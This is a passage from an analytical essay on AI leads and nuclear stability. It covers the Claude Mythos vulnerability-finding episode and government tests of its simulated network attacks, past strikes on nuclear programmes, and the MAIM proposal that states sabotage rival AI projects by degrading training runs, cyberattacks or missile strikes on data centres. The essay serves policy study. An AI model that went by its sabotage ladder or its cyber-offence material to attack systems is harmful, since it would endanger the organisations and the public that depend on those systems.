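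Winter-Levy finds cyberattack the most plausible route. An attacker who broke into a rival's nuclear command network might delay the order to retaliate long enough to hunt down submarines and mobile launchers. But states protect these networks heavily, with several separate systems, some of which may not be digital. The attacker cannot test its software on the real network without risking discovery, and the rival could take the intrusion for the start of a nuclear attack. Some states have also prepared for losing contact with their leaders. British submarines, for example, carry a "letter of last resort", which may tell the commander to launch if the country has been destroyed.

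The case that nuclear deterrence would survive is strong if AI improves over years, and weaker if superintelligence arrives within months. Even with superintelligence, the leading state would have to act on a plan it had never tried. The US had a nuclear monopoly after 1945 and did not use it to conquer the Soviet Union, partly for moral and political reasons. A government might be equally reluctant to use an AI advantage, but its rivals could hardly count on that.

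### Copying and adoption

A decisive lead also has to last long enough for the leader to use it. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. Delaney suggests that a large gap in capabilities might never open if a follower could keep stealing model weights well into an intelligence explosion. But stolen weights still need chips to run on, so espionage could close the gap in model quality without closing the gap in how much AI each side can run, which is where the American lead over China is largest.

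Adoption slows the leader as well. Fearon gives the example of an AGI that works out how to make drone swarms perform extremely well. Someone still has to build the factories and settle thousands of production details, and then the armed forces have to make thousands more decisions about how to use the drones. People in these organisations disagree and keep information to themselves, and even the most intelligent design can't prevent that. New chip factories also take years to build.

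Aschenbrenner would answer that robots and AI managers could do most of this work. That may eventually be true, but people would have to build the first robots and factories at roughly today's speed. Software is the main exception, because a state can use a new hacking tool on the day it gets one, without a factory and with few changes to its forces. A short lead should therefore matter more in cyber operations than in almost any other military field.

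### Claude Mythos

A lead of this kind appeared in 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The model was general-purpose, but its coding skill made it unusually good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker crash a program, steal data or take control of a computer. Anthropic said that within a few weeks Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

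Mythos found, for example, a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. In the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, it combined several flaws to go from ordinary user access to complete control of a machine. The developers had fixed all of these flaws before Anthropic described them.

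Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, got access for defensive work, as did more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Some partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in presenting its model as exceptional, but the British government's AI Security Institute tested the model separately. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test. In the first, models had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of the expert-level tasks, and Mythos succeeded in 73% of them. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network,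 which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The simulated network had no active defenders, and Mythos was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to them, and that nobody could yet say how it would do against well-defended ones. Mythos failed to complete a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment, although it got stuck on the ordinary computer systems and never reached the industrial equipment.

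The known government responses in the first weeks were fairly modest. Anthropic said it was discussing the model's offensive and defensive capabilities with US officials. The AI Security Institute advised British organisations to install security updates, control access and keep good logs. JPMorganChase, one of the eleven partners, published *Beyond the Benchmarks* in May 2026, which reports that some people in China called Mythos a "reverse DeepSeek". In January 2025, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that the gap between the US and China was narrower than many Americans thought, and Mythos suggested the opposite. CNAS reports that the American and Chinese leaders also discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, but it does not connect the meeting to Mythos.

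### How long the lead lasted

Anthropic extended its lead before any competitor is known to have caught up. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that Britain's AISI tested a newer version of Mythos in May. The model completed the company network test in six of ten attempts and the industrial simulation in three of ten, and did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

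Within six months, access to these abilities had widened from about 50 organisations to a much larger group of approved users. *Behold Mythos!* describes the release of a successor, Claude Mythos 5, to selected partners, and of Claude Fable 5, a public version with safeguards that block dangerous uses. On 6 October, Anthropic opened its cyber programme, which included access to models such as Mythos 5.1, to any security team that qualified.

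It is not clear whether a Chinese developer has matched Mythos Preview, or when. JPMorganChase wrote in May that China would develop comparable technology but gave no date. If China's average lag of about seven months held for this capability, an equivalent would have been due around November 2026. The lag could have been longer, because Chinese developers could not openly buy access to Mythos Preview and train their own models on its answers. It could also have been shorter than it looked, because a government with such a hacking tool would have good reason to keep it secret.

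### What a few months were worth

Mythos gave its holders a useful advantage, and they used it mainly to repair software. Each repair leaves less for a Chinese equivalent to find later, so the benefit of using the lead defensively can partly outlast the lead. A state could instead have kept the flaws secret and stockpiled them for breaking into its rivals' systems. The public record cannot rule out that an American agency did some of this. Such a stockpile would lose value as developers found and fixed the same flaws.

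Having more compute may matter more here than having the model first. The AI Security Institute found that Mythos was still improving when it reached the test's limit on how much text the model could process. A state with many chips could therefore search more code and make more attempts with the same model than a state with few. If China matched Mythos but could run only a fraction as many copies, the United States would keep an advantage in cyber operations even after losing its lead in models. That advantage might be large, though the tests on undefended networks cannot establish this.

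Nothing publicly known about the episode suggests that Washington could use Mythos to force concessions from Beijing, let alone threaten its nuclear forces. Attacking a company network without defenders is also a poor test of whether a model could attack a nuclear command system. Anthropic wrote that Mythos was another reason for democracies to keep a "decisive lead", but it used "decisive" much more loosely than people who write about the nuclear balance do.

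But Mythos provides little evidence about superintelligence. The lead was short and mainly in one field, and a private company held it and shared it with the people who could fix the flaws. An intelligence explosion would produce a lead that widened and extended to many fields, and a government might control it. The episode is fair evidence about leads that do not compound, but it cannot show whether a later lead will compound.

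Anthropic also announced its model, which a secret government project might not do. Beijing would then have to guess what the secret model could do.

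## When states attacked nuclear programmes, and when they held back

States have attacked nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times since 1941, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. They planned attacks several other times but held back. These cases are the closest precedent for an attack on a rival's AI, since the attacker usually hoped that destroying a few expensive buildings would keep the other side from getting a powerful new technology.

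### China, 1963–64

President John F. Kennedy badly wanted to keep China from getting nuclear weapons. One adviser recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese test was likely to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Burr and Richelson (2000) used declassified documents to reconstruct what his administration, and then Lyndon Johnson's, considered doing about China's programme. The documents contradict McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to both presidents, who later dismissed the discussions as "talk, not serious planning or real intent".

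In April 1963, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, America's top military officers, sent the Pentagon's civilian leaders a list of ways to make China accept a ban on nuclear tests. The options ranged from propaganda, sabotage and a blockade to conventional bombing and a tactical nuclear weapon. The Chiefs thought open force was unrealistic if the United States acted alone, because China might retaliate, the fighting might spread, and Washington would struggle to justify the attack to other countries. With Soviet cooperation, they thought, China might give in quickly. Less orthodox ideas also circulated. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) reproduces a diary entry about a White House meeting that June. The State Department cut the entry's passage on an "accidental drop" from its official document series.

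Washington therefore turned to Moscow, which was falling out with Beijing. In May 1963, Bundy proposed private talks about the Chinese programme to the Soviet ambassador, who declined. In July, Kennedy told his envoy Averell Harriman, who was in Moscow to negotiate the test ban, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the programme himself or accept American action. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy meant a military strike. He was prepared to offer concessions for Soviet help, and had suggested giving up a planned NATO nuclear force that Moscow disliked.

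Khrushchev was not interested. He told Harriman that a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained". In *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, Harriman reported that he was using talks about the spread of nuclear weapons to "hammer away at China", but that the Soviets had brushed the subject off several times. In *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition of a Nuclear-Weapons Capability*, a State Department intelligence memorandum, Hughes (1963) judged that the Soviet leadership clearly did not want China to have the bomb either. But Khrushchev could hardly plot with Washington against another communist state while he and Mao Zedong were competing for the loyalty of communist parties around the world.

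Taiwan was more willing. In September 1963, Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed commando raids on China's nuclear sites. Kennedy, who had been through the failed landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba in 1961, asked whether planes could carry 300 to 500 men that far inland and whether the Chinese would shoot them down. The two governments agreed to set up a planning group. The Joint Chiefs drew up a plan for conventional bombing, but it needed a great many flights. Probably for that reason, they suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same sites.

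Meanwhile, Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded in October 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not alter the balance of power in Asia. The United States could devastate China and was still out of China's reach, so he expected Beijing to use its weapons mainly to deter attacks on its own territory. He did foresee political trouble, because China's neighbours might become more accommodating towards it.

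The following April, Johnson (1964), in *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action Against the Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities*, assessed the case for attacking. Destroying the sites would have removed an immediate reason for India, and perhaps Japan, to build nuclear weapons. But he identified serious problems, which he set out in this study and in a summary that June:

- An attack would put the sites out of operation for four or five years at best. China would probably rebuild underground, with better air defences, and Washington would have to decide whether to attack again in worse conditions.
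- American intelligence knew of only two production sites, at Baotou and Lanzhou, and could not be sure that there were no others.
- For a more permanent effect, the United States would have to destroy research facilities and probably kill scientists and engineers. Aerial photographs could not identify the laboratories, and such an attack would be even harder to justify.
- China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in East Asia.

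Some officials thought that Robert Johnson was too relaxed. George Rathjens of the government's arms control agency argued that losing even two or three of its largest cities would hurt the United States far more than a similar loss would hurt China. In an October 1964 report, the Pentagon warned that by 1980 a serious conflict with China might kill 100 million Americans (Burr, 2014, *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*).

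Kennedy's successor, Lyndon Johnson, decided on 15 September 1964 whether to attack China's nuclear programme. According to Bundy's record of the day, published in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001), the president's advisers opposed an unprovoked American attack but wanted to approach Moscow again. Ten days later, the Soviet ambassador told Bundy that Chinese nuclear weapons would be of no importance against either the Soviet Union or the United States. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

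Washington had several reasons not to attack, and the documents do not show which mattered most. The president was running for election on a peace platform and wanted to avoid a war with China over Vietnam. An attack would only delay China's programme, and Moscow would not help. By then many officials also thought they could live with a Chinese bomb. Kennedy had called the prospect intolerable, but he died before Robert Johnson finished his study of military action, and Burr and Richelson think nobody will ever know what Kennedy would have done. The episode is therefore weak evidence that a government convinced of the danger would hold back, but better evidence that careful analysis can make both the danger and the benefits of bombing look smaller. Over the next four years Washington still tried to keep advanced technology from China's nuclear programme, relying on American and allied trade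 controls much as it now does to restrict China's access to AI chips.

The test also showed that an attack might have hit the wrong plant. American analysts had expected a bomb made with plutonium from a reactor at Baotou, but radioactive debris showed that China had used enriched uranium. It came from a plant at Lanzhou, which Robert Johnson had called "incomplete and possibly incompleteable" but which had been making bomb-grade material since January. Johnson had thought that Taiwanese saboteurs might manage to destroy Baotou, but that would have left Lanzhou running.

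Five years later, the Soviet Union came to share Kennedy's view. During border fighting with China in 1969, it threatened to attack China's nuclear facilities, although it is unclear how serious the threat was. China already had nuclear weapons by then, and the Soviet Union did not attack.

### Iraq and Syria

Israel attacked in two cases where it faced a single important target. On 7 June 1981, its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad. According to Fuhrmann, the raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and destroyed Israel. Iraq was poorly placed to retaliate because it was fighting Iran. Iranian jets had slightly damaged the reactor the year before.

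Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated that the Osirak raid delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by 15 years. The political scientist Richard Betts argues in *The Osirak Fallacy* (2006) that there is no evidence of any delay, and that the raid may have accelerated the programme. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) finds that the attack forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route, but also triggered a secret weapons programme where none had existed. Despite gross inefficiencies, that programme had brought Iraq to the threshold of a nuclear weapon a decade later.

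Much of this dispute depends on what Iraq could have done with an intact reactor. France had supplied it for peaceful purposes, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) were supposed to make sure that Iraq used it that way. The raid closed off Saddam Hussein's easiest route to a bomb if he could have diverted plutonium without the inspectors catching him. Otherwise, it gained Israel little time and gave him a reason to try harder. After the raid, France, his main supplier, refused to help his nuclear programme. Braut-Hegghammer's account seems the most convincing, since it explains both the technical setback and the greater effort that followed. It gives little support to a figure like 15 years.

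Secrecy made the next attack less effective. When the United States bombed Iraq's nuclear sites in the 1991 Gulf War, some escaped damage because American planners did not know they existed or where they were. A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center warns that an attack can drive a weapons programme underground while giving outsiders a false sense of security.

The attack on Syria had a clearer result. In September 2007, Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building at al Kibar with North Korean help and had not yet started up. Israel had first asked the United States to bomb the reactor. President George W. Bush thought this would be easy but refused because he expected "severe blowback" from attacking a sovereign country without warning or an announced justification.

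Syria had missiles and chemical weapons but did not retaliate for the raid on al Kibar, and few foreign leaders condemned it. Israel did not publicly admit responsibility until 2018, which made it easier for the Syrian government to do nothing. Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more, and is not known to have built another reactor. That makes the raid probably the most successful of these attacks, although the civil war that began in 2011 would have made it hard for Syria to continue its nuclear programme anyway.

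### Iran

Iran was a harder target because it had several nuclear sites, some of them underground. The first major attack on its uranium enrichment programme was Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010. It made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant spin at damaging speeds while showing their operators normal readings. Centrifuges enrich uranium, which can then fuel a reactor or, at higher levels of enrichment, a bomb. Most experts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, which wanted to slow the programme without a war.

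Stuxnet probably destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Some American officials thought it had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years. Outside experts were more sceptical, because Iran replaced the broken machines and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Iran had no obvious attacker to bomb in return, but American officials later blamed it for cyberattacks on American banks.

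On 13 June 2025, Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, air defences and missile forces, and killed several nuclear scientists. The United States joined on 22 June, attacking the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. Both governments said they wanted to stop Iran from building a bomb. Unlike Syria, Iran retaliated. It fired hundreds of ballistic missiles at Israel, killing about 30 people, and fired a smaller number at an American air base in Qatar. The fighting ended after 12 days.

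The attacks severely damaged Iran's enrichment plants, but officials disagreed about how long they had set back the programme. A leaked early assessment from the Pentagon's intelligence agency put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon's spokesman later said one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. His inspectors also lost track of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. A country that still has such a stockpile may need only a small hidden plant to finish enriching it, even if it has lost its large ones.

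Nobody will find out how long Iran would have taken to recover, because the United States and Israel went to war with it again in early 2026. This time they attacked its leadership and armed forces much more widely, and Iran retaliated against targets that included data centres in the Gulf. The effect on Iran's nuclear programme is difficult to separate from the effects of the wider war. Robert Johnson had warned in 1964 that bombing would only postpone the problem and that the attacker would then have to consider bombing again, as the United States and Israel did in less than a year.

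### What predicts an attack

The best-known cases may not be typical. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. States were more likely to do so if they had previously been in violent conflict with the target country, if its government was highly autocratic, or if the two countries' foreign policy interests diverged. The prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers.

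That last result is surprising because governments often give these reasons for holding back. Fuhrmann himself writes that the United States left Chinese and North Korean facilities alone partly because it thought the military consequences would be too severe. India called off a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s, in part because its officials feared condemnation. One possible explanation is that attacks are too rare for a statistical test to detect a deterrent effect reliably. Another is that leaders cite these risks when they do not feel threatened enough to accept them. Either way, the study gives reason to doubt that fear of retaliation will always stop a frightened government.

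In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps applied their findings to Iran. They thought an attack was less likely than the news coverage implied, mainly because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with Iran. Israel had carried out the only two peacetime attacks since 1941, each after several wars. The prediction looks wrong because Israel did eventually attack Iran, but it did so only after the two countries had fired on each other directly in 2024, which fits the paper's reasoning fairly well.

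They also studied whether attacks work, using 16 cases from 1942 to 2007. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme, but only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. Attacks worked best when they came long before the target could build a weapon, but that is also when they are hardest to justify under international law.

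A statistical analysis from the Rising Powers Initiative, a research programme on emerging powers, found that a country's overall risk of being attacked rises as it gets closer to having nuclear weapons. Once it has them, the risk drops sharply, but not below that of countries that never sought them.

If Chinese AI were a nuclear programme in a country without nuclear weapons, Fuhrmann and Kreps's results would make China a likely target for the United States, because the two countries fought each other in Korea, their interests diverge, and China is highly autocratic. The results fit a Chinese attack on the United States less well, since every non-nuclear state attacked in Fuhrmann's survey was non-democratic. But these patterns come from countries that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, so they are a poor guide to what either power would do to the other.

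### How far the analogy with AI holds

Israel was most successful when it could delay a nuclear programme by destroying one building. AI in both the United States and China has no such target, because it runs in so many data centres. In this respect, it is closer to Iran's nuclear programme than to Iraq's or Syria's, which were far less spread out.

Chip factories are a closer match. During the Second World War, the Allies believed that a plant in German-occupied Norway was the main bottleneck in Germany's nuclear programme, because it supplied heavy water, which some reactors need. British commandos failed to destroy the plant in 1942, bombers set production back by a few months in 1943, and in 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water to Germany. TSMC's factories in Taiwan are a similar bottleneck outside the territory of the main rivals. But American companies depend on TSMC even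 more than Chinese ones do, whereas the Allies did not need the Norwegian plant.

Civilian use has given nuclear sites only limited protection. Osirak was officially a civilian research reactor, and Iraq repeatedly bombed the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which West German companies were building, during its war with Iran. Attackers worried that the same equipment could help to make bombs. Frontier models raise a similar problem because the same model can write software for a hospital or look for flaws in a rival's military networks. However, a large data centre may serve thousands of businesses, including some from countries outside the dispute. Destroying it would harm many more outsiders than destroying Osirak, which was not yet running.

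A data centre also contains less that could poison people nearby. Beyond Nuclear International's *Nuclear costs of the Iran War* (2026), an article from an anti-nuclear group, describes Bushehr as a potentially catastrophic target, because bombing an operating reactor can spread radioactive material. This danger has sometimes meant that attackers had to strike before a reactor started up. In 1963, the United States tried to have a Taiwanese spy plane photograph Baotou with an infrared camera to find out whether the suspected reactor was already "hot", and therefore off limits. Israel bombed both of its targets before they went into operation. A government can wait to bomb a data centre until after it opens, so it has less reason to rush.

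Nuclear programmes also have thresholds that outsiders can recognise, such as starting a reactor, enriching uranium to bomb grade or testing a weapon. American intelligence misread much of the Chinese programme, but satellite photographs of the test site still gave it some warning. AI has no equivalent of a nuclear test site. A satellite can show that a data centre is growing, but not whether the model inside has become dangerous. A government might therefore keep putting off a decision, or attack too early, because it cannot tell how much time it has left.

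Rebuilding is harder to compare. Robert Johnson estimated that China would need four or five years to rebuild its nuclear sites. A large data centre now takes two years or less to build, although replacing the chips could take longer. In both cases, know-how survives the destruction of a site. Fuhrmann and Kreps pointed out in 2012 that Iran had enough trained people to rebuild on its own, and some attackers have targeted such people. Georgia Tech describes data showing that at least four countries have captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists from nine national nuclear programmes. AI knowledge is more widely spread, among thousands of researchers at competing companies and in published papers.

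The largest difference is that the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. None of the countries that Israel or the United States bombed in these cases could have answered with a nuclear strike. Attacks on the nuclear sites of nuclear-armed states are much rarer. The main example is from 1991, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor. The United States was already bombing Iraq heavily, and the missiles landed far from the reactor.

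## The 2025 proposal to deter an AI race by sabotage

At least one AI writer has cited the raid on Osirak as a precedent for bombing data centres. Eliezer Yudkowsky is a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence could kill everyone. In March 2023 he called in TIME for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

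In 2025, two years after Yudkowsky's proposal, *Superintelligence Strategy* by Hendrycks and colleagues described how rival powers might sabotage each other's AI projects, with missile strikes as a last resort. Yudkowsky wanted to stop everyone from building superintelligence, including the countries carrying out the airstrikes. The 2025 paper is mainly concerned with a state that tries to build it before its rivals.

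### Yudkowsky's treaty

Yudkowsky expects that if anyone builds a superhuman AI under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth will die. He declined to sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause because he thought it asked for too little. He proposes an indefinite halt that would bind governments and militaries as well as companies. Countries would shut down their large clusters, track all sales of AI chips, and cap the compute that anyone could use to train a model, lowering the cap as algorithms improved.

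Under these rules, large training runs would be illegal in the United States as well as in China. Yudkowsky wrote that China had to see that the United States "is not seeking an advantage". A government that bombed Chinese data centres while expanding its own would not be following his proposal.

Some people took the article as a call for nuclear strikes. In notes added over the next two days, Yudkowsky rejected this reading and defended the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He meant that the allies should destroy the site with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He also wanted them to announce this policy well in advance, because if Russia, for example, expected them to back down, it might go ahead with a data centre that they were determined to bomb. Yudkowsky pointed out that this danger would exist even if the allies were wrong about the AI, since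 they would act on what they believed.

He admitted that it would be extraordinary to attack a country for breaking an agreement it had never signed, and gave Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a precedent. Without that raid, he wrote, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait. The precedent is weaker than he suggests, because Braut-Hegghammer found that the raid triggered Iraq's secret weapons programme, and because Israel did not have to fear nuclear retaliation.

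Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt his proposal, but MIRI has kept working on a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe AI applications.

### Why sabotage might be the default

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. His co-authors were Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They use the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) for a situation in which rivals sabotage any bid for AI dominance. The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which a country that strikes first can expect devastating retaliation.

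Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival close to superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether the rival keeps control of its AI or loses it. Beijing would then have reason to stop an American project whether or not it expected the engineers to keep control. American promises to use the AI peacefully would be little comfort even if the engineers kept control, and irrelevant if they lost it.

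States also have the means to act. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, points to the huge data centres that frontier developers need, the fragile supply chain for the best chips, and what it calls remarkably lax security at most AI companies. A government that understands all this should expect others to sabotage a bid for dominance, and so should not make one.

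*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes mainly to deter an "intelligence recursion", or fully autonomous AI research and development. A recursion could set off an intelligence explosion, and the lack of close human oversight would raise the risk that the developer loses control. Even an unsuccessful attempt could damage relations. In one of the paper's scenarios, a US government project keeps control of a recursion but never reaches superintelligence. The balance of power hardly changes, but Beijing still condemns the attempt as a severe escalation.

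Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the AI powers' situation. Their evidence is that states have the motive and the means for sabotage, so the claim is a prediction about how governments would behave. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), wondered why nobody had yet observed threats or sabotage beyond export controls. Hendrycks and Khoja say many American national security analysts already understand the argument, and that "we should assume" Chinese analysts are just as alert. A military planner could reasonably assume this, but it is weak evidence of what the Chinese leadership believes.

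The paper also recommends that states preserve and strengthen MAIM, and critics complained that its forecast was hard to tell from its advice. A person could accept either without the other, since sabotage might be likely but a terrible basis for peace, or a good basis that governments never adopt.

*Superintelligence Strategy* combines MAIM with nonproliferation, which includes keeping advanced chips from spreading uncontrolled, and competitiveness, which means not falling behind in AI. The paper therefore supports some AI denial and a strong American industry, but opposes a race for a monopoly on superintelligence.

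### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses on an escalation ladder, from mild to extreme:

1. espionage, to find out what a rival is building and how far it has got
2. covert sabotage, such as secretly degrading a training run
3. overt cyberattacks that disrupt the project
4. kinetic strikes on data centres
5. broader hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI

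If Beijing learned that an American company was about to let thousands of AI agents design its next model, it might first tamper with the training run so that the model came out worse than expected. If the company repaired the damage and carried on, Beijing could openly disable some of the company's computers and explain why. It would consider missile strikes only if that failed too.

Abecassis gives two reasons to escalate in steps: the rival gets several chances to back down, and the attacker finds out whether a milder measure is enough. He also notes that the first four steps inform or carry out deterrence by denial, because they target the AI project itself. The last step, threatening the rival's other assets, is deterrence by punishment, which tends to be less stable.

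The proposal includes several measures to limit escalation. Governments would tell each other which AI projects they would find intolerable and how they might respond. They would develop effective cyberattacks for sabotaging projects, so that nobody has to use missiles. They would also build large data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people nearby. An attack could still harm people thousands of miles away, since a remote data centre might run software for hospitals there.

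Transparency would help governments tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs consumer services. Inspectors could use AI to check a site, and chips could report their location. Hendrycks and Khoja see these measures as the beginnings of an enforceable agreement, because few states would accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop cheating. They expect MAIM to hold off a dangerous race for some years, until states can move to something more stable. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are not advocating attacks.

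Critics first tested the analogy with nuclear weapons. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make MAD effective, including an unmistakable trigger, an identifiable attacker and weapons that survive a first strike, and find that AI sabotage lacks or may lack most of them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that several of the seven are irrelevant because MAD works through retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state would interrupt a rival's project before it finished. A developer who expects to lose a training run has reason to hesitate even if nobody could prove who ruined it.

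MAIM has fewer requirements than MAD, but they are hard to meet. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which treats mutual threats of sabotage as a possible default, stability would require each side to see enough of the other's work and be able to sabotage it.

### Seeing a rival's progress

Jason Ross Arnold sets out the problem of visibility most fully in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published by AI Frontiers, where Hendrycks is editor-in-chief. A better algorithm may matter as much as more chips, and satellites can't photograph it. DeepSeek's model of January 2025, which cost much less than its American competitors, surprised senior American officials. A rapid breakthrough could also be over before spies reported it. At least a dozen American companies were developing frontier models, many of them at several sites.

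Overestimating or underestimating a rival's AI progress could be disastrous. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, Washington might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack needlessly. If American spies missed a new kind of model, China might gain a decisive lead before anyone responded. Each government would also know that the other was worried about such mistakes, which would give both a reason to attack early.

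The two countries are probably also unequal in how well they can monitor each other's AI progress. Arnold thinks China has the easier task, because American companies have poor security while the Chinese state watches its own developers closely. But Chinese companies publish many of their models, so anyone can examine those.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They argue that intelligence agencies will spy on foreign AI projects whether or not anyone believes in MAIM, and that the transparency measures would give them better information. Abecassis finds the last point circular because, in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a state uses the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections it cannot tell when to carry out the threat.

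The reply is right that MAIM did not create the problem, but a policy of attacking when certain evidence appears makes bad evidence more dangerous. A government that misreads a rival's progress today may waste money on a crash programme, but under MAIM it might sabotage a harmless project.

### Finding a red line

A red line is a threshold that triggers a response when crossed. Abecassis argues that a useful red line must be impossible to avoid on the way to the forbidden result, and that the other side must be able to monitor and understand it. A recursion meets the second requirement poorly, because AI already does part of the work of AI research, and its share could rise from 50% to 60% to 70% without any obvious moment for Beijing to object. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing" problem, after the tactic of taking a little at a time.

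Drawing the line at some earlier ability would also be hard. Models improve in many ways at once, so a developer trying to build a better programming assistant may also make it better at AI research. Even developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a given task. They can also improve a model a good deal after training, such as by giving it better tools.

Abecassis also notes that some people think a recursion could finish too quickly for others to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have it taking months to years, which would leave plenty of time. They also deny that deterrence needs an exact line. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never specified how destructive, yet nobody has tested the threshold by taking down the American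 power grid. Governments could also use talks to make a vague line clearer, and a first act of sabotage would show that a rival had crossed it.

The power grid is an imperfect comparison. An attacker may not know how much damage would provoke nuclear retaliation, but both sides would know that the power had gone out. With AI, they could disagree about whether anything had happened. There may also be other reasons why nobody has taken down the grid.

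Abecassis would move the line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centres, because outsiders can monitor those far more easily than a model's abilities. This brings MIRI back to something like Yudkowsky's treaty, in which the size of a cluster can be enough to break the rules. Such a line would have a serious drawback, because it would also delay many harmless uses of AI. It would be even more disruptive now than when Yudkowsky wrote, since states have built so much of what it would forbid.

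### Threatening a nuclear power

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published within days of the original paper, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Delaney adds that China apparently could not launch its long-range missiles in a way that showed Washington their warheads were conventional. American commanders might therefore mistake a raid on data centres for the start of a nuclear war.

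Cyberattacks would be easier to threaten, but they carry some of the same risk. Wildeford and Delaney note that, under America's 2018 nuclear policy, a sufficiently damaging cyberattack might prompt a nuclear response. China's leaders might prefer the uncertain danger of American superintelligence to the risk of nuclear retaliation.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM depends neither on retaliation nor on knowing who was responsible. They compare it to how the United States has disrupted Iran's nuclear programme without waiting for Iran to attack. But Iran had no nuclear weapons. Their reply is much more convincing for covert sabotage than for missiles, because Washington would know at once where missiles came from.

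The proposal's use of the American nuclear threat also creates a tension. If that threat has protected the power grid despite being vague, it should help protect American data centres too. The more effective the threat is as a deterrent, the harder it is to believe that Beijing would openly attack an American AI project.

The RAND authors also doubt that the threat would be painful enough to deter a state. A state would lose about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it may do better to continue and see whether the attack comes. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds that the first state to reach superintelligence could probably prevent its rival from attacking, which is a reason to hurry.

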